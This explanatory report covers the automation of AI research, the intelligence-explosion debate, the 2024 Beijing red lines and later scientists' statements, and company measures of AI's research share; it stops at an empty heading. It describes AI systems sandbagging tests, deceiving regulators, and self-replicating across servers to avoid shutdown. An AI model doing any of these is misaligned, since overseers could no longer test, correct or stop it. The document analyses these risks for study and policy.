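# Risks from automating AI research, and the scientists' warning of 2024

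## What does it mean to automate AI research?

AI R&D is the research and engineering that produces new AI systems. It covers the ideas, code, data, experiments, training and testing behind each model. Automating AI R&D means having AI systems do some or all of this work in place of people. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, already use their own models to help build the next ones. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives March 2028 as the company's target date for an automated AI researcher.

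Automating AI research raises worries that automating other fields, such as materials science, does not. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), warns that people may lose the ability to understand and control how AI systems come about, and may have less time to respond as those systems improve. In March 2024, scientists from China and the West met in Beijing and asked that no AI system be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. The scope of such a request depends on what AI research consists of and how much of it a machine does.

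### How a frontier model gets built

A frontier model is a large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers that a training process adjusts automatically. People design the network, gather the data, write the training code and test the result. Much of this work is drudgery. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* describes researchers changing settings, running thousands of tests and comparing outputs. According to OpenAI, most of the effort goes into getting one more improvement into a core training run, and a failure at any step can hold up everything else.

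The work starts with a choice of what to try, perhaps a new network design or a different way of rewarding correct answers. Researchers form hypotheses, rank them and divide up the compute, that is, the computing power for training AI systems, running them and doing experiments. An agent, an AI system that pursues a task over many steps using tools such as a computer, can suggest ideas and propose the next step in an investigation. The choosing has stayed mostly with people. At OpenAI, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the text that researchers' coding agents produced up to August 2026. (A plan takes far fewer words than a program, so volume of text is a weak guide to influence.)

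Then someone has to turn the idea into code, usually by changing a very large existing codebase. Agents now do much of this work. An engineer describes the goal, and the agent writes the change, runs it and fixes what breaks. The engineer reviews the result, also with automated help. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes an automated reviewer that checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they enter the company's codebase.

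Developers prepare training data at the same time. People decide what kinds of text, images or worked problems a model should learn from, and language models do much of the sorting. In this technique, known as "LLM-as-a-judge", a model evaluates material that a person would once have had to read. Toner and colleagues report that developers use it on a massive scale to filter training data and grade solutions to problems.

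A full training run costs too much for trial and error, so teams first test ideas on small models and extrapolate. A scientist designs a fair comparison and decides whether to believe the outcome, while an AI agent can launch the runs, adjust the settings and collect the results. Anthropic reports that its model Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out an experiment that someone else has specified well.

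The next step is the large training run, in which the network learns from an enormous body of data. It can last three months or more. People decide when to start, how much compute to commit and whether to stop. During the run, somebody has to watch for faults, and an agent can do this. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little else. Claude tried one setting at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging option and confirmed a fix in about two hours. The company would have expected the work to take two to three days.

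After the main training run, developers train the model further, in a stage they call post-training. Much of this is reinforcement learning: the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. People choose which behaviour to reward. Agents can build the practice tasks, known as environments, and one developer's employee told the CSET workshop that he was using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand of them, far more than he could have made himself. An AI system that builds tasks or scores attempts shapes another model's behaviour quite directly, because the next model learns from any badly built task or careless score.

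Testing covers both what a model can do and whether it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend. Agents can write tests, run them and review the transcripts. People still decide whether to release a model, and OpenAI lists this among the decisions it reserves for its staff, along with setting research priorities and judging which results to pursue. Developers commonly use a new model inside the company before releasing it to the public, a practice known as internal deployment, so a model may already be helping to build its successor when it launches.

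Real projects do not follow these steps in order. When the research group Epoch AI listed the tasks of AI R&D, it considered sorting them by training stage but decided against it, partly because a task such as writing experiment code occurs in nearly every stage. Its *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) instead sorts more than sixty tasks into six kinds of work: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating.

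A coarser division, between research engineers and research scientists, has been useful for guessing what machines will take over first. Engineers mostly build and run things, while scientists mostly decide what is worth building and what the results mean. For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed researchers who thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas. Two years later, that order has held at least at Anthropic, which finds that Claude still trails its staff most in choosing goals.

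### Why software gains come back faster than hardware gains

Developers can improve AI by getting more and better chips, or by getting more out of the chips they have. The second route, called software progress, includes better data, algorithms and code, and better management of the research itself. The distinction matters because the two kinds of gain feed back into research at very different speeds.

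If an agent finds a way to run a model of the same quality with half the computation, the developer can use it almost at once on the chips already in its data centres. Those chips can then run twice as many agents, and the extra agents can look for the next improvement. An agent's design for a better chip speeds up research only after a factory has made the chip in quantity and someone has installed it.

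Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) roughly estimate these delays in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*. The main delay for software is training a new model, which takes about three months. Post-training improvements take much less time. Designing a chip takes many months. Factories can start on a new design within weeks, but they roughly estimate that making as many chips as already exist would take about a year. Adding production capacity means building new factories, which takes years. These delays affect generation time, which is how long it takes an AI system to help build a better one in one round of the loop.

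They also expect machines to take over software work first, because it is entirely digital and AI companies hold detailed records of how their own staff do it. By contrast, much of the know-how in chip-making passes from master to apprentice in other companies, and hardware experiments have to happen in the physical world.

### Assistant, agent, unattended pipeline

"Automated" can describe anything from a search tool to a laboratory that runs without people. Epoch AI rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. The ratings are Epoch AI's subjective judgements, but others have adopted the scale, including Anthropic, which uses it to measure its own research.

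At the lower end of the scale, the AI system is an assistant. The researcher directs the work, asks the system for a few lines of code or an explanation of an error message, and reviews everything it produces. Anthropic dates this way of working to 2023–2025, when its staff copied a chatbot's output into their text editors.

When a researcher hands over a whole sub-task, such as finding out why a training run is slow, an agent may work for hours, pass parts of the job to other agents and return with a diagnosis and a fix. At level 4, which Epoch AI calls "leads", the agent completes most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. OpenAI's "research intern", a goal the company says it reached in September 2026, is around this level. It carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would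 take a skilled researcher a few days. Among the tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half had needed at least one human intervention.

Anthropic found that in ordinary programming sessions with its coding agent, people made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the execution decisions.

A further stage would be a pipeline that runs without people, in which AI systems pick the question, do the work, judge the result and build it into the next model. Small versions of parts of this pipeline exist. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), by Chan, Winter and colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, cites a system that generated research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading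 machine-learning conference. Workshops can be less strict than the main conference, and producing a paper is a much smaller task than producing a frontier model. Anthropic had not reached this stage by September 2026, when it said that Claude "leads" 26% of its model research and development, as reported in Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026).

One company can work at several of these levels at once, with agents debugging almost alone while people debate strategy. This often makes it hard to say whether a tool has replaced a researcher or only helped one. Toner and colleagues do not make this distinction and count any use of AI that accelerates AI R&D as automation. For safety, what people can check matters more. The user of an assistant sees each piece of work before it is used. A supervisor of agents sees results and perhaps a sample of the work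 behind them. In an unattended pipeline, people see only what the monitoring shows.

### Recursive self-improvement and the intelligence explosion

Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems help to build better AI systems, which in turn help to build still better ones. Companies disagree about how much AI involvement the term requires. Fortune reports that some apply it to any AI feedback on the improvement of a model, and others only to AI that does the job with full autonomy. Anthropic reserves it for a system that designs and develops its own successor without people. Under the broader definition, the process is already under way. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that developers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. The broader definition is more useful because it leaves open how strong the feedback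 loop is, which is what the serious disagreements are about.

An intelligence explosion is an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. The term comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in the mid-1960s that a machine far better than any human at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a still better one, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Davidson and colleagues quote Good as calling the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make".

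Good's argument gives a reason to expect a loop. It does not establish how fast the loop turns, because it leaves out how hard each further improvement is to find. Some invented numbers show why this matters. Say that each generation of AI systems makes research 20% faster, but that the next improvement of the same size takes 30% more work. Every round then takes about 8% longer than the one before. AI systems are improving their successors the whole time, and progress slows down. Raise the 20% to 50% and each round takes about 13% less time than the last, so progress accelerates. (The actual estimates and the equations behind them are a later subject.)

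Recursive self-improvement can go on for years without an intelligence explosion. Davidson and colleagues think an explosion is plausible, but they say that progress might slow again after the initial speed-up from automation if the feedback were too weak. They also point out that if AI systems replaced human researchers and worked many times faster, progress could jump to a much higher speed and stay there. Years of advances would then fit into months, even though no round of improvement was quicker than the last.

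AI systems could speed up research a great deal while people still did some of it, so full automation is not a strict threshold either. The most discussed version is the software-driven intelligence explosion, which comes from better algorithms, data and code on roughly constant hardware. Chan and colleagues concentrate on it because software gains can be used in further research almost immediately.

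### A feedback loop, or better tools?

People who accept these definitions still disagree about what is happening inside AI companies now. In July 2025, CSET held a day-and-a-half closed-door meeting with some of them, including researchers from frontier developers, forecasters and policy experts. Toner and colleagues write that, to some observers, the use of AI in AI research looks like the early stage of the loop that Good described. Others think it looks more like the move from machine code to modern programming languages, or from paper to spreadsheets, which brought a real gain in productivity while people continued to run the work.

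The participants often talked past one another, which the report attributes to their different pictures of how automation proceeds. In the first, AI does a growing share of the work, and a productivity gain of perhaps 20% grows to tenfold, then a hundredfold, then a thousandfold. In the second, AI's share grows in the same way, but the resulting discoveries are too meagre to sustain the process, and capabilities level off early. In the third, AI masters coding and experiments but never the planning of whole research programmes, so the human part limits the pace. In the fourth, each time AI takes over one kind of task, progress turns out to require another kind that only people can do, so research may move very fast with people still at the centre of it.

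New evidence does not easily settle the matter, because each side can interpret it to fit its existing view. At the time of the workshop, frontier models had trouble operating a mouse and keyboard. A sceptic could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone who expected fast progress could blame the software around the model and predict quick improvement. Similarly, when the share of automated tasks rises, those who expect fast progress see momentum, while sceptics reply that tasks that are easy to specify and check were bound to be automated first.

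Better chips have long powered the tools that engineers use to design better chips. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this precedent but think AI may differ, because as AI systems replace people on more research tasks, each software advance speeds up a larger part of the process that produces the next one. This can in principle be observed, though mostly from inside the companies. Toner and colleagues propose watching, among other signs, whether researchers who hand their old tasks to AI agents keep finding new tasks that the agents cannot do.

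## What did the scientists warn of in 2024?

The request made in Beijing in March 2024 came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing convened the first meeting near Oxford in October 2023, ahead of the British government's AI Safety Summit. Participants wanted developers and governments to keep AI systems from crossing "red lines", which are limits on what the systems may do or be able to do. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) describes a proposal to require operators to shut down any system that crosses a red line, along with every copy of it. At the second meeting, participants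 drew up a list of red lines.

### Two days in Beijing

The Safe AI Forum, which organises the dialogues, held the second one with the Beijing Academy of AI, a Chinese research institute, on 10–11 March 2024. According to the organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the scientists spent the first day discussing technical research and possible regulation, and agreed on a statement. On the second day they presented it to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI developer 01.AI. The organisers report that the officials "expressed enthusiasm", but do not name or quote any of them.

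Twenty-four people signed, according to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China #13*. Three of them, Bengio, Yao and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, had won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. The signatories also included Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice minister of foreign affairs; Xue Lan, a Tsinghua dean who works on AI governance; the leaders of the Beijing Academy of AI; and some British government officials. At least three worked at Chinese AI developers: Tian Tian, chief executive of RealAI; Zhang Peng, chief executive of Zhipu AI; and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance. Zhang Peng and Li Hang had not previously expressed major concern about the risks of frontier AI. The organisers' list of Beijing signatories, in *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, includes nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

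The extent of the Chinese government's support for the statement is unclear. *Chinese and western scientists identify ‘red lines’ on AI risks*, a Financial Times report on the meeting reprinted by Today in the Markets, interprets the officials' presence as tacit endorsement. That seems reasonable, although attending the meeting did not commit the government to anything. Sheehan (2024) wrote in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* that by August 2024 safety had become a higher priority for Beijing but remained tied to geopolitical competition and technological advancement. Two months later, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) saw a "surprising convergence" between Chinese and Western understanding of the risks. Its evidence included an official study guide, edited in part by President Xi Jinping, that linked AI safety to national security.

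### The five red lines

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) opens by warning that unsafe AI may pose "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". The signatories expected the risks from misuse and loss of control to grow as machines approach or surpass human intelligence. They wrote that coordination between scientists and governments across borders helped to avert a nuclear catastrophe during the Cold War, and that humanity needs to coordinate in this way again.

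People close to the organisers have taken this parallel seriously. *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* (2024), an article in the magazine Noema, whose publisher co-hosted the next dialogue, compares the meetings to those that followed Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell's 1955 manifesto against nuclear weapons. The parallel supports the argument that rivals can share an interest in avoiding disaster. It helps less with enforcement, because copies of a computer program are harder for inspectors to count than missiles.

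The first of the five red lines, headed "Autonomous Replication or Improvement", is the one that bears on AI research. It rules out AI systems that can replicate or improve themselves "without explicit human approval and assistance". A second sentence extends the limit to creating new AI systems "of similar or greater abilities". Without that sentence, someone could have argued that a model that trains a better successor has not improved itself, since its own program is unchanged. The extension brings AI R&D automation within the red line, at least where people do not both approve and help. The signatories did not say how much approval or help would be enough.

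Under the next three lines, no AI system should take actions that "unduly increase its power and influence". No system should substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons. And no system should be able to carry out on its own cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.

The last line, on deception, protects the other four by ruling out any AI system that can "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or how able it is to cross one of them. A regulator who wants to know whether a model can break into a bank has to test it. If the model can recognise the test and fail on purpose, the result is worthless, as it would be for tests of self-replication or weapons knowledge. The word "consistently" seems to exclude a system that misleads its testers once by accident.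 It also makes the line difficult to check, because the better a system is at such deception, the less evidence testers will find.

### How the signatories wanted to enforce them

As the first step in their enforcement plan, the signatories wanted governments to immediately require registration for AI models and for training runs above certain thresholds of compute or capability. A government would then know about the most advanced AI within its borders and could stop a dangerous model from spreading or operating. The signatories did not propose figures for the thresholds.

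Registration in one country does little if a developer can move to another, so the scientists also proposed a penalty for countries with inadequate rules. National regulators would adopt common requirements, and an international audit would check whether each country's rules met them. Each country's own regulator would examine individual models. Access to global markets would depend on passing the audit, so a government that declined to regulate would put its companies' foreign sales at risk. This gives governments a commercial reason to take part. The scheme needs the large markets to agree on it first, and the signatories left the design of the necessary treaties and institutions to others.

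The signatories put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show convincingly that their systems will not cross a red line, for instance through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. This matters because a test can miss a dangerous ability. A model that passed would be cleared if the regulator had to prove danger, but may well need more evidence if the developer has to prove safety. The signatories wanted the testing methods ready before there was any meaningful risk of a system crossing a red line. To keep pace with AI development, they also recommended automating the evaluation of models, "with appropriate human oversight". Testing is part of AI R&D, so they were asking for some automation of AI R&D while drawing a red line at unsupervised self-improvement.

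Finally, they called on AI developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI R&D budgets on safety. Concordia AI reports that one signatory, Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, supported a lower minimum of 10 or 15% at a public discussion later that month. For comparison, he said that makers of nuclear plant equipment spend 95% of their R&D costs on safety.

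The statement was not binding. Concordia AI, which was otherwise enthusiastic about the agreement, pointed out that Zhipu and ByteDance had not committed to any concrete safety measures when their staff signed it. The statement's value was that governments might later build on it.

The signatories asserted that self-improvement is dangerous enough to prohibit but did not explain why, which is the most important gap for AI research. They described no mechanism by which an AI system that improves itself would cause a catastrophe. They gave no probability, and their only indication of time was "within our lifetimes", so a reader who doubted the danger had nothing to test. The heading also joins two different worries. A system that copies itself onto other people's computers may be hard to switch off even if it never improves. A system that designs its successor may never leave its developer's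 data centre, and the danger would then be how fast its abilities grow or what aims the successor has. People who disagree about the reasons can still sign the same prohibition, which may be why the text is so brief.

### The *Science* paper of May 2024

A longer argument, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), appeared in the journal *Science* on 20 May 2024, just before a second AI summit, in Seoul. At least eight of its 25 authors had signed the Beijing statement. The paper explained how control might fail. The reward signal that trains an AI system usually captures only part of the developer's intention, so the system may learn to pursue something else. Training data never covers every situation, so a system may also behave in undesirable ways when it meets a new one. A capable system with the wrong goals would have a reason to avoid human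 intervention, and could do so by copying itself across servers around the world, as computer worms do.

This is a mechanism for the copying half of the first red line. The paper covers the improvement half much more briefly. It says that progress in AI "also enables faster AI progress", citing the growing use of AI assistants in programming, data collection and chip design. It later lists the potential to "progress explosively" among the ways AI differs from other technologies. It does not estimate how strong the feedback is or discuss what might limit it.

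The scientists' case for urgency rested mostly on trends that didn't depend on AI speeding up AI research. Investment in training the leading models was tripling every year. Each year, AI chips were also becoming 1.4 times more cost-effective and training algorithms 2.5 times more efficient. Together, these trends increased the effective resources behind a leading model roughly tenfold a year (3 × 1.4 × 2.5 = 10.5). The scientists saw no fundamental reason for progress to stop at human level. They thought society must take seriously the possibility that AI would outperform people in many critical domains "within the current decade or the next".

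The scientists also said governments should adopt policies that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones. Rules would then be strict if progress was fast and relax if it slowed, and people would not have to agree in advance on when the milestones would be reached. Until such laws existed, companies should make "if-then" commitments, naming the safety measures they would take if tests found a red-line capability in one of their systems. The scientists repeated the call for a third of R&D budgets to go to safety, and cited an estimate that only 1–3% of AI publications were about it. They also criticised existing government initiatives for often leaving out systems still in R&D, the stage at which an AI system would help to build its successor.

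In the University of Oxford (2024) press release for the paper, Russell anticipated the complaint that regulation stifles innovation, saying, "There are more regulations on sandwich shops than there are on AI companies." The comparison fairly illustrates how little regulation there was, but not what the proposed rules would cost or whether they would work.

### Venice and Shanghai

The dialogues resumed in Venice in early September 2024 and dealt mainly with enforcing the Beijing red lines. According to the organisers' *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), the participants drafted a statement in the first half and presented it to policy experts and former heads of state in the second. The New York Times, in a report that Portside republished, noted that some of the Chinese research institutions involved receive state funding and advise the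 government. This time the signatories included Sam Bowman, a researcher from Anthropic.

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) asked states to cooperate on AI safety and keep that work separate from their competition over AI capabilities. National authorities would register models, share incident reports and agree in advance on what to do in an emergency. Developers would have to show those authorities that none of their systems, whether released or still in development, will cross red lines such as those on the Beijing list. New "early-warning thresholds" would mark the capability level at which a model might come close to a red line. Models below the threshold would need only limited testing, while developers of models above it would have to submit a safety case, defined as a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the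 design is safe. The statement suggested that states could require independent experts to approve the safety case before any further training.

The signatories also addressed verification, the weak point in the Cold War comparison. They wrote that trusted verification methods had enabled states to commit to past agreements, and they therefore called for international research funds to develop such methods for AI, including audits, software logs and mechanisms built into chips. The Venice text refers to self-improvement only indirectly, through the Beijing red lines, so it did not advance the case for prohibiting self-improvement beyond where it stood in March.

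Futurism, a technology news site, found the Venice statement strong on what people should do about the risks but relatively vague on what the risks were and how they might come about. Russell offered something like a reply in January 2025, when he explained the idea of red lines to reporters in Hong Kong. In an interview for *Behavioral red lines highlighted for AI safety* (Gu, 2025), he said that general-purpose AI can go wrong in so many ways that nobody can easily write down what it means to be safe. But people can write down some things they definitely do not want AI systems to do, he said, and governments can ask developers to show, before release, that a system will not do them.

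This is a good reason to prefer a short list of prohibitions to a full theory of safety, and many safety rules in other fields are written that way. But it does not explain why self-improvement belongs on the list. Helping terrorists make a biological weapon is obviously wrong, whereas AI companies exist to make AI better. Russell's own examples that day were unauthorised replication, breaking into computers and advising terrorists. His proposed check would also come late for AI research, since developers use new models internally before releasing them. The Beijing and Venice texts are better on this point because both cover systems under development.

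According to the Venice organisers, Ya-Qin Zhang said that many governments, including China's, had used the dialogues' statements as a source for their policies and regulations. As one of the founders, he was well placed to know, but he was not a neutral judge, and he gave no example.

The fourth dialogue, in Shanghai on 22–25 July 2025, focused on deception, the last of the Beijing red lines. Its signatories wrote that some AI systems already show the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) identifies this as the main change, because the earlier statements had placed the risks largely in the future. Concordia AI's chief executive was a signatory. The participants again called for safety assurance from developers and for red lines, this time "global" and "verifiable" ones. They also wanted an international body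 to coordinate standards, and research into AI systems designed to be safe from the start.

Zheng Nanning, a computer scientist who had briefed the Chinese Communist Party's Politburo on AI in April, gave the clearest account that week of the danger of self-improvement. He spoke outside the dialogue, at the World AI Conference in the same city. According to Concordia AI, he argued that AI was showing a capacity to improve itself, and that once it was in charge of its own training, it would develop faster and could go beyond what people can forecast or control. He covered safety and governance on one slide, so the argument was still a sketch, but it linked self-improvement to faster development and then to loss of control, which the Beijing signatories had not done. Also at the conference, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI released a framework for managing the risks of advanced models.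 It treats uncontrolled autonomous AI R&D and self-replication as separate risks, each with its own warning signs.

The dialogues then turned to more immediate threats. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) describes a fifth meeting on AI-enabled cyberattacks and the misuse of biology. The signatories mentioned loss of control over increasingly autonomous systems as one of the broader challenges ahead.

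### From a prohibition to an analysis

In September 2026, when AI systems were already writing most of the code at the leading developers, a group of well-known scientists returned to the subject of self-improvement. Chan and colleagues' paper has 22 authors, including Hinton, Bengio and Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. The warning also gained senior people from the companies doing the work, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Seven of the 22 had also co-written the *Science* paper, which the new paper cites. It does not cite the Beijing statement, which was unusual for its joint Chinese and Western authorship. None of the new paper's authors gives an affiliation with a Chinese institution, and Yao, Xue Lan and Ya-Qin Zhang, who had signed in Beijing and co-written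 the *Science* paper, are absent.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* describes the mechanism that was missing in 2024, a feedback loop in which AI systems enlarge the research workforce that builds their successors. The paper lists four things that could slow the loop: new ideas become harder to find, compute and data run short, some tasks are hard to automate, and some steps, such as long training runs, take time. It reviews the evidence for each, which it describes as preliminary and sometimes mixed, and supports its argument with calculations, so a sceptic can now dispute a particular number or assumption.

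They also distinguish three dangers that the first red line had grouped together. AI capabilities could grow faster than society can adapt. People could lose oversight of AI research and then control of the systems it produces. And whoever held the most advanced systems could escape the usual checks on power, even if the AI did exactly what its owners wanted. The authors set these dangers against possible benefits, such as medical cures that arrive years or decades early.

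The Beijing signatories had wanted to forbid AI systems from improving themselves unless people approved and assisted. Chan and colleagues start from the fact that companies are already deliberately automating their research, so they ask policymakers to find out how far this has gone, to develop ways of steering and constraining an intelligence explosion, and to prepare society for one. They want governments to consider options that include limiting how fast capabilities may increase, but they do not call for a general ban, and they warn that governments could abuse some of the powers involved.

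Press coverage was less cautious. In *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, Olson (2026) reported for Axios that, according to the authors, AI models able to automate their own improvement "will" create an intelligence explosion. The authors wrote that it "could" happen, and Olson noted later in the article that they consider it far from certain.

Four authors list an affiliation with OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft. They have first-hand knowledge of the work, which almost nobody who signed in Beijing could claim, and their employers have a commercial interest in continuing it. That interest may partly explain why the new text doesn't propose a ban, though Hinton and Bengio, who signed the prohibition in 2024, also put their names to the new text.

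## How much AI research can AI do today?

AI systems now write most of the code at the leading developers, and they can finish many well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They do much worse at tasks with no known answer to check against, such as designing a test that experts would want to use. It is less clear how much this has sped up AI progress. The companies hold most of the evidence and have only recently begun to publish some of it.

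### What the companies measure

The simplest measure is the share of a company's code that AI writes. Anthropic's models wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's code before February 2025, when it released an early version of its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic reports that they wrote more than 80% by May 2026. In a securities filing that October, it reported a share of over 90% for September.

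The May figure covers lines that entered the production codebase. Anthropic's leaders were already quoting 90% or more then, because they also counted scripts and experimental code. Some of the rise between May and September may therefore be due to a difference in definition. The share also becomes less informative as it approaches 100%, since it can't exceed that however much the models improve.

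Measures of code volume have no maximum score. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and more than 45 times as much in the third quarter, according to the October filing. Anthropic said that even the eightfold increase almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity, because line counts don't measure quality.

Coding is only part of AI R&D, so Anthropic published a broader measure in September 2026. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking the share of AI R&D done by AI, how well people oversee the agents, and how a developer divides its compute. It is the source of the figure that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's model research and development.

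IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic estimated the share of its internal AI research and development that Claude leads. The company took about 15,000 model development tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July 2026, and grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then studied how staff did each kind of work and how much AI contributed, and a separate copy of Claude rated each kind on Epoch AI's automation scale. Claude "leads" work rated at least 4, the level at which people only supervise. The share of work it led rose from under 1% in February 2026 to about 26% in August. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it with full autonomy.

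So the 26% doesn't measure how much of Anthropic's research labour Claude supplies. Claude could write all the code for a project and still not lead it, if an engineer had to keep redirecting the work. A measure with a cut-off can also jump suddenly. If many kinds of work were just below level 4 in February, a modest improvement in the models could have raised them all to level 4 by August.

The larger weakness is that Anthropic's own models gather the evidence and do the rating. An agent logs everything it does in detail, while a researcher may settle a project's direction in a conversation that nobody writes down, so a rater working from records could easily give the agent too much credit. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor these figures, which would help.

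OpenAI mostly measures how heavily its researchers use agents. It reports that by mid-August 2026, agents in its research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. Before June, they had been running for less time than people worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI computation a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth more than $7,000. "Researcher" includes people who build infrastructure or manage projects. OpenAI is therefore putting a great deal of machine labour into research, but these figures don't measure the results, since an agent can run all night without finding anything.

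Some of OpenAI's other figures come closer to measuring results. Each active experimenter was running more experiments in August than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, although the company also had much more compute by then. Researchers were asking for less help on one of the main internal technical support channels. Attendance fell at several teams' troubleshooting office hours, and one team stopped holding them. OpenAI also found that agents succeeded more often in July than in January on tasks of several lengths. An AI classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI left out the uncertain ones. That probably favours tasks that are easy to check, which are also the ones agents do best.

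### Tasks with a checkable answer

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has the best-known outside measure of how much work an agent can do alone. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, most of them in software, and gives AI models the same tasks. A model tends to succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, and METR fits a curve to this decline. The model's time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which the curve passes a 50% success rate.

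*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, up from about an hour in March 2025. It found that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase in a year. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

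A model with a horizon of 27 hours completes about half the tasks that take a person that long, which does not mean it can replace someone for 27 hours. It may finish the tasks it completes far sooner than a person would, because the horizon measures a task's difficulty by human working time, not by how long the model runs.

The measurement depends heavily on how long the tasks take people, which is uncertain for long tasks because few people attempt them and some fail. METR bases a task's length on the average of the successful attempts, and estimates it where nobody succeeded. ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, reworked the analysis to allow for this uncertainty in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons changed much more. Taking failed human attempts into account raised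 them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

An error that large would put a 27-hour horizon anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The exact horizon matters less than the trend, because at the present pace horizons grow by a factor of 2.3 in a little over four months. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would bias the trend as well. Those people would work faster and make the long tasks look shorter than they are, so METR would be understating the progress of the newest models.

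Software tasks in general are only indirect evidence about AI research. Anthropic runs a more specific test on each model it releases. It gives the model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make that code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code four times faster. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about three times faster on average, and in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster.

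Anthropic warns against treating the 52-fold figure as a speed-up in its real training runs, because the result depends on how inefficient the starting code was. Engineers have presumably already removed the easy waste from a frontier model's training code. The test is still informative because each model worked on the same problem, and their results can be compared with a person's. In eleven months, the models went from doing slightly worse on this measure than a skilled researcher does in half a day to doing far better.

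In its most ambitious published experiment, Anthropic gave agents a whole research problem: whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. This matters for safety because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Researchers study it by training a strong model on a weaker model's answers, some of which are wrong. They score a method by the share of the gap it recovers between the weak model's own performance (the floor) and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers (the ceiling). If the floor were 60% accuracy and the ceiling 80%, a method that brought the strong model to 70% would recover half the gap.

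Two human researchers worked on the problem for about a week and recovered roughly 23% of the gap. A group of Claude agents then proposed and tested their own hypotheses, shared their findings, and recovered 97%. In the invented example above, the people would have reached about 65% accuracy and the agents more than 79%. The agents worked for a total of 800 hours and used about $18,000 of compute, or $22.50 per agent-hour.

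This is good evidence that agents can design experiments, since they designed all of them. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, so the agents always knew whether an idea had worked. They also put in roughly ten times as many hours as two people would in a normal working week. And the winning methods did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. A method can score well on small models partly by exploiting their peculiarities, and a researcher who wants to supervise large models would count that as a serious failure. (What such experiments mean for the safety of future systems is a later subject.)

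### Research without an answer key

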